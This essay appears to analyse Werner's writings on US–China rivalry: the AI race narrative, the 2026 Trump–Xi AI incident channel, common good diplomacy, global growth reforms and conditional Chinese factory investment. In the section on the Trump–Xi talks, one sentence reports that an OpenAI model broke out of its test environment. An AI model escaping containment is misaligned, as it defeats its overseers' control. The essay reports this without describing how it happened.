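Werner's 2023 brief discusses AI indirectly, through House committee testimony by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Schmidt said that the United States must keep its technological lead over China and that "the future of free societies" was at stake. Werner notes that Schmidt was a major investor in military uses of AI, and presents the testimony as one of several examples of Americans treating China as the embodiment of everything that threatens them. He argues that anyone who accepts this picture has to want every Chinese initiative to fail, perhaps especially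 the beneficial ones. By that logic, it would be bad for a Chinese AI system to discover a cancer drug. Werner objects to how Schmidt described the stakes, but doesn't forecast what AI will be able to do.

### Is the race a product of insecurity?

According to the AI race narrative, the United States and China are competing for AI supremacy, and one will win, with intolerable consequences for the other. Werner's framework suggests that policy and insecurity created this contest and that the technology did not make it necessary, though Werner does not state this himself.

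In Werner's account, both governments need new sources of growth and expect AI to be one, and each fears that the other will lock it out. Washington restricts chip exports, Beijing responds by building an industry that needs no American parts, and Americans take that industry as proof that China is racing them. By this reasoning, if both countries had a secure share in the gains, a Chinese advance in AI would worry Americans about as much as a good new car from Germany does.

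Job losses from AI would worsen the rivalry, because on Werner's account lost jobs helped turn Americans against China. AI could also supply the growth that both countries lack. Which effect prevails would depend largely on who receives the income, as it did under market-led globalization.

However, American AI companies also race each other. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google operate under the same government and courts, and they still hurry to release stronger models. Some of the speed therefore comes from the prospect of profit and would remain if the US and Chinese governments became friends. Werner could reply that these companies have common ground rules, as his first condition requires, and compete without trying to exclude one another. But two companies can compete fairly over a product that harms everyone else. His framework is about how rivals treat each other and gives no reason to expect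 friendlier rivals to build AI more carefully. Freer trade in chips might even speed up AI development in both countries.

Other critics question the idea of a race for reasons that have little to do with economic insecurity. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, thinks the two countries are pursuing different goals. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the difference to both Beijing's priorities and the constraints on Chinese industry. A company that can't buy enough of the best chips has good reason to make its models cheaper to run or to focus on using them in factories. If so, American export controls helped create the difference, and it could shrink once China makes better chips. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology fellow at the Asia Society, rejects the idea of a race altogether in the Council on Foreign Relations interview *The Myth of the AI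 Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* examines who spread the idea. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, policy circles in Washington came to believe that AI as capable as people was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning lasting dominance. On this view, the United States had to stop China from getting there first. Some of the officials involved had come from research on threats to human survival or from the commission that Schmidt chaired.

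This account fills a gap in Werner's argument. He explains why anxious leaders would welcome such a story but says little about how it reached them. It also complicates his argument, because people who believed those three things would have wanted to beat China even in a booming economy. Companies gained from the story, but that doesn't make it false.

Some security analysts have also stopped describing AI competition as a race. In a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Daniel Remler argues that advanced Chinese AI systems threaten American security however large the American lead is. CNAS (2026) summarizes his advice as a shift away from the "relative framing" of a race. So an official can stop talking about a race and still see China's AI as a danger.

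### The case for racing

In June, Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) played a clip of Interior Secretary Doug Burgum saying that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Analysts have developed the military case behind such remarks. Ferguson (2026) argues in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* that AI is changing what determines military power. In CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), Bill Drexel compares AI's likely effect on world politics to that of nuclear weapons. He argues in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* (2026) that the two countries are also competing over the ethical character of a technology that will shape more and more of human experience.

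If they are right about military power, prosperity would not end the race. An AI system that could break into an enemy's networks, or design weapons faster than the enemy could counter them, would be valuable even when the economy was doing well. Werner's framework offers a partial answer, since governments fear a weapon less when they trust its owner. The United States does not race Britain or France in nuclear arms, for example. But those countries are old allies, and Werner proposes a much looser relationship with China. Relying on trust is also risky because governments can change their intentions in a few months, and a decisive lead might be permanent.

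It is uncertain whether such a lead is possible. Bessent said in the same Brookings episode that China was trailing "substantially", but two months later *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (Kynge, 2026) described Chinese models as catching up with American ones. A lead of a few months would be decisive only if the leader could use it to pull further ahead, for instance by having AI build better AI.

Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg oppose both limits on AI and the kind of diplomacy Werner favors. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that countries are investing so heavily because AI could greatly amplify a state's power. In a companion analysis, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) dismiss the Pentagon's hope of a "decent peace" that China could accept, because Washington cannot make that choice for Beijing. They want to deter China and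 frustrate its "revisionist designs". They also cite the strategist Colin Gray's essay *The Arms Race Is About Politics*, whose title Werner could agree with. He and they disagree about what Chinese leaders want. Werner's framework directly addresses that question, but the strength of his answer depends on his reply to Doshi.

Werner has less to offer on verification. Governments can count missile silos in satellite images, but the images don't show what a data centre is computing, and a finished model can be copied. A common good would give each government less reason to cheat on an agreement, but it wouldn't help either one catch the other cheating. If the reward for cheating were lasting dominance, even a small chance that the other side would cheat could be too much to accept. Inspectors could try to track the chips and electricity used to train the largest models, since training takes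 huge amounts of both. Export controls make that harder to arrange, because they encourage Chinese companies to stockpile chips and conceal where they got them.

### The Trump–Xi talks on AI

In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons, a modest step that the two governments could build on. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, calls the agreement the leaders' first substantive joint statement on AI's dangers to national security.

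When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI, which they agreed to call "super intelligence", and a channel for reporting incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, notes that the White House did not define an incident. The two governments also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Two days before the state visit, Trump had told the United Nations that the United States "totally rejects" global control of AI, and after the talks he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

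That same week, OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its most capable models after one broke out of its test environment. Prescott (2026), in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, warns that people may remember the summit as "a fatal blunder" if a worse incident happens before real safeguards are in place. He adds that the channel might be no more than phone calls between Bessent and a Chinese vice premier.

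In a November speech reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent described a fuller agenda, saying the two sides expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). When the leaders met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump again opposed global AI rules and Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

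By Werner's standards, the channel is a weak rule with no common good behind it. A government that thinks AI supremacy will decide the course of the century has little reason to tell its rival that its own best model has escaped. Still, in 2026 Beijing agreed to work on both military communications and AI incidents, even though Werner had described it as resisting American proposals for crisis management and neither country had carried out the economic reforms he calls for. Fear of an accident that would hurt both countries may have been enough for a first step.

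## What Werner would do about it

Werner wants to intervene at several points in the chain of causes he describes. He expects a different kind of diplomacy to reduce suspicion between the two governments, and reform of the world economy to end the shortage of growth behind that suspicion. Both would take many years. His May 2026 proposal for Chinese investment in American factories under strict conditions is smaller and could start sooner.

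### Common good diplomacy

Werner thinks Washington often resists Chinese proposals just because they are Chinese, even when they would relieve the pressures driving the two countries apart. In the second Quincy Institute brief of 2023, he sets out an alternative he calls common good diplomacy. He wants American diplomats to ask whether a proposal would leave more room for every country to gain. They should praise and build on proposals that would, and negotiate with China to change those that wouldn't. They should criticize the results of Chinese policy without attacking Chinese leaders' motives. This approach applies to the diplomacy that sets international rules. Americans could still compete with China as hard as they liked within those rules.

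Critics in Washington say that projects financed by Chinese loans in poorer countries often fall short on labour rights and the environment, and Werner told Wilson that the criticism is valid. He would draw Chinese lenders into projects that the World Bank or the African Development Bank also finances, rather than try to discredit the loans. They would then have to meet those banks' standards. He hopes this would also encourage China to lend more, since its funding for such projects has dropped in recent years.

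On security, Werner tries to ease American fears of losing power to China. He supports Beijing's call for developing countries to have more say in the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund and similar bodies. China would gain influence, but so would Brazil, India and Indonesia, which sometimes oppose it and could help to check it. This is a reasonable answer to the fear that China will run the world's institutions. It does less to ease fears about the Chinese navy, because votes in these bodies don't change the military balance around Taiwan.

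Werner notes that Washington now subsidizes favoured industries much as Beijing does. He proposes that the two governments jointly write rules for such policies that would also let poorer countries use them. He includes climate change because it could make every other shortage worse. He criticizes China for building coal plants at an "alarming rate", but adds that in 2023 it was on track to install more solar capacity than the United States had in total. He would expand joint research and have the two countries share the funding of clean energy in the developing world.

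Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, thinks Washington has already tried cooperation. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *China Challenge* (2024), a debate with Werner, she said that Beijing often cancels military talks over unrelated offences and that it withheld virus samples during the pandemic despite earlier agreements. Werner replied that mutual hostility explains why both sides behave counterproductively. This is hard to test because it can be used to excuse almost any Chinese refusal. He has better evidence in the 2014 Ebola epidemic and the Paris climate agreement, when the two governments worked closely together and Xi was already in power. Those cases show that cooperation is possible under Communist Party rule, though they came before relations collapsed.

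### A program for world growth

The 2024 Quincy Institute brief addresses the two imbalances that Werner blames for slow growth, one between workers and business and the other between rich and poor countries. To correct the first, he wants a global system of labour rights as strong as the one that protects investors. A company can often bring a claim before an international tribunal if a foreign government seizes its factory, but a worker fired from that factory for organizing a union usually has no comparable recourse.

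For the second, he wants far more development investment in poorer countries and universal public goods, including healthcare, education, housing and clean energy. He would also loosen intellectual property rules so that more companies can use existing technology. He thinks all countries should be free to build up their own industries, not only those strong enough to break the rules.

Werner insists that this is more than redistribution. If rich countries just gave money to a poor town, its people could buy more only because taxpayers elsewhere could buy less. If the money paid for a reliable power supply and a road to the port, local workshops could run all day and sell their goods abroad. The town would produce more every year, so wages could rise without reducing profits. Its workers could then buy Chinese machinery or American software, giving companies from both countries new customers.

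The two main reforms, investment and labour rights, depend on each other. Investment without labour rights could repeat the pattern of market-led globalization, when factories produced more than their workers could afford to buy. If wages rose without investment, employers could leave places they had chosen for their low costs. Many developing countries have resisted labour clauses in trade agreements for that reason, suspecting that rich countries want to keep out their goods. Werner would apply labour standards everywhere, which would stop countries from undercutting one another, but the poorest would still need investment to arrive before the standards or with them.

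The case for looser patents is less certain, because they spread inventions faster but also reduce the reward for making them. If Overholt is right that automation eliminates most factory work, growth abroad would restore fewer American jobs than Werner hopes. That growth could still give American companies less reason to see Chinese success as a threat.

### Chinese factories in America

In the policy note, Werner argues that the United States has fallen behind China in batteries and electric vehicles and should now do what China once did. China let foreign companies in but required them to share technology and serve local goals. The United States could let Chinese companies build plants if they transferred technology to American firms, bought parts locally and met high standards for pay and working conditions. American workers would get jobs, and American companies would learn from more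 advanced competitors. Chinese companies would regain access to a rich market, and people in both countries would have something to lose from a conflict.

Werner's model is a law that the European Commission has proposed for Chinese investments of more than €100 million. An investor would have to meet four of six requirements, which cover local ownership, joint ventures, technology transfer, research commitments, local employment and local production. A Chinese battery maker could keep its research at home and own most of the plant if it met the other four.

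Werner cites the American response to Japan in the 1980s as a precedent. Many Americans feared then that Japanese companies would wipe out American manufacturing. The US government restricted some imports, negotiated with Japan and encouraged Japanese companies to build in America, where they now account for nearly a third of car production. Werner concedes that this success lowered labour standards. He wants Democrats to demand union neutrality agreements, in which an employer promises not to campaign against a union.

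The comparison has limits. Japan was an ally with American troops on its soil, so its car plants raised few military worries. American fear of Japan also faded in the 1990s as the Japanese economy stagnated, so it is hard to know how much the factories helped.

The Asia Society's *Direct Select Chinese FDI to Build American Factories* (2025) recommends a more cautious start, with a few investments in sectors such as industrial machinery and consumer goods, and tighter security screening. That would be safer, but Americans would learn less from it than from investments in batteries and electric vehicles, which Werner chose because China leads in them. He also thinks delay would weaken America's bargaining position, because China now wants access to the American market badly enough to accept demanding terms but might refuse them once it is more advanced.

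### Cass's objection

Oren Cass, chief economist at the conservative think tank American Compass, opposes any Chinese direct investment. In a March 2026 letter to Trump (American Compass, 2026), he warns that Chinese companies would steal American technology and use state subsidies to undercut American firms. He argues that once they dominated the market, they could move vital production back to China and leave the American heartland emptier than before.

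In the policy note, Werner calls this "catastrophizing" that comes from a loss of confidence in America. He says Chinese firms aren't scheming to destroy the country, but will take the easiest and most profitable path if nobody stops them. In *Trump Returns to Beijing* (2026), a Quincy Institute panel discussion held before the summit, he said that neither Chinese nor American companies can be trusted to treat their workers well. For him the important question is whether the government regulates them.

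A lack of confidence may explain why Cass's warning appeals to people, but it doesn't show that the warning is wrong. Werner's conditions are a better response. If a Chinese company left after training American engineers and building up local suppliers, an American firm might be able to take over much of the work, whereas a company that had imported its battery cells and kept its software to itself would leave the town with an empty building. Price is harder to control, since a company could meet every condition and still use subsidies to sell below cost until its American competitors closed. Werner says the government should limit and channel competition, and those limits would presumably have to cover subsidies of this kind.

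Cass's second objection is that if America began to accept Chinese investment, the allies it has pressed to refuse that investment would accept it too. Western companies would then hesitate to build new plants because they would expect to face Chinese competitors everywhere. Werner's survey of other countries provides a partial answer. Canada is seeking Chinese car factories and South Korean battery makers already rely on Chinese parts, so the bloc that Cass wants to protect is already weakening. Cass could reply that Europe is still undecided and that a change in American policy would determine its choice.

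### The May 2026 summit

The proposal appeared two days before Trump reached Beijing. China agreed to buy American farm goods and Boeing jets and reopened its market to American beef and poultry, according to China Briefing's *The Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). The two governments also planned a Board of Trade for "non-sensitive goods" and a Board of Investment, though Fortune's *Trump says China agreed to buy $17 billion of American beef* (2026) found few details of either. They adopted the phrase "constructive strategic stability", which mattered more to Beijing than to Washington, according to Brookings' *What Beijing got from the Trump-Xi summit* (2026).

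Relations improved a great deal after the tariff war of 2025, though neither country carried out anything like Werner's reforms. Other writers explain the improvement without such reforms. Singleton (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, describes a stalemate that produces "stability without settlement". Walker argues in *Slouching Toward Beijing* that the American position softened because Trump was never a China hawk and no longer has the officials who made his first term look hawkish.

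Werner partly agrees with Walker. In the policy note he calls conditions "ripe for a breakthrough" because Trump regards China as a tough competitor rather than an enemy plotting America's downfall. Werner gave individual leaders little weight in his 2022 account of the rivalry, but they matter more in his remedy. The two positions are compatible because a leader may resist economic and political pressures he did not create, though his successor might give in to them.

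In his essay for The Nation, Werner welcomes the calm but calls it an "unsound peace". He points to the billionaires on Trump's plane and to Trump's promise that his "very first request" would be for Xi to open China to them. Werner blames the earlier peace between elites for the popular anger that ended it, so he expects a new peace on the same terms to revive that anger, which the national security officials who favour confrontation could exploit.

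His description of the trip is fair. According to The Asia Group's *Trump and Xi Left the Hardest Questions for Next Time*, almost every executive in the delegation came home with tangible gains, much as in the 1990s. His prediction that the peace will be short is less secure, because by his own account elite business ties kept an unsound peace for decades the first time. His best reason to expect a shorter one now is that growth is slower and there is less to share. Friction continued after the summit, but Singleton's stalemate would produce the same friction. The Pentagon blacklisted the Chinese carmaker BYD in June, and The Star's *China voices ‘serious concern’ over new US curbs in trade talks* (2026) reports that Beijing expressed "serious concern" about new American restrictions in a call.

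Werner's investment plan could be open to his own criticism. It too relies on deals between large companies, and one of its most prominent supporters is Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley. Its conditions distinguish it, because they would direct some of the gains to workers and local suppliers. In September Trump said he would be "okay" with Chinese car plants in America if they hired Americans, according to Chi (2026), in *US' open door for Chinese automakers little more than a verbal gesture*. Hiring Americans is only one of Werner's conditions. Without the others, the plan would become the kind of bargain he condemns, and he says Democrats would have good reason to oppose it.

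Even the full plan would only partly meet the standard in Werner's essay, which calls for a world that no longer sets American workers against Chinese ones. A unionized battery plant in Michigan would help people there, but it would not raise the pay of workers in Shenzhen and might take orders away from their factories.

### Whether either government would do it

The investment plan is the easiest of Werner's proposals, and it has already met strong resistance. Martina and Lawder of Reuters noted that Chinese direct investment in the United States had fallen dramatically by March 2026. That month John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, warned that new openings would "reward firms" that had harmed American workers, according to the committee's *Moolenaar* (2026). In *Why ‘reverse tech transfer’ from China won’t happen in the US*, Seth (2026) reports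 that experts believe political opposition is blocking technology transfer in the car industry.

The administration was divided. China Money Network's *China Considers BYD for Xi’s US Summit Delegation* (2026) reports that Farley discussed joint ventures in America with the White House, and that a 100 percent tariff still kept Chinese electric cars out. But in September 2026 officials attacked Ford over its existing deals with Chinese companies, according to Paul Tan's Automotive News' *Ford blasted by Trump administration over deals with Chinese companies* (2026). One Chinese industry figure quoted by Chi pointed out that a plant would take three or four years to build, and that another administration might have changed the policy by then.

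The global program requires much more. In the 2024 debate with Tobin, Werner said he was optimistic about cooperation "in the abstract" but "very pessimistic" about the leaders then in power. On the Quincy panel, he noted that Trump doesn't believe in climate change, which rules out a large part of common good diplomacy for now. In The Nation, he doubted whether the United States would ever give up power voluntarily, and called this perhaps a bigger question than whether China would cooperate.

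Werner concedes that China would be difficult too. The second brief of 2023 says that high inequality and weak public services hold down Chinese consumption and push companies to export, and that Beijing has not proposed global standards to correct this. In the debate, Werner said that China is also automating its factories without spreading the gains widely enough to create a prosperous consumer market. The Nation essay says that better labour rights and higher consumption in China would require "difficult negotiations".

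This probably understates how hard it would be for China's leaders to accept strong labour rights. They have said for years that they want households to spend more, but strong labour rights would let workers form unions that the Communist Party does not control. The Party has spent the past decade imprisoning or silencing people who tried to organize independently. A faster-growing world economy might make the Party feel safer, but Xi could also conclude that prosperity had vindicated his methods.

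The plan also faces a circular problem, because the insecurity that reform would relieve makes leaders hold on to power and distrust their rivals, which keeps them from agreeing to reform. Werner recognizes this and looks to other countries and to movements outside government for pressure. He told Wilson that complaints from close allies had helped soften the Biden administration's language on China after its first two years. But the administration kept its chip controls and later tightened them.
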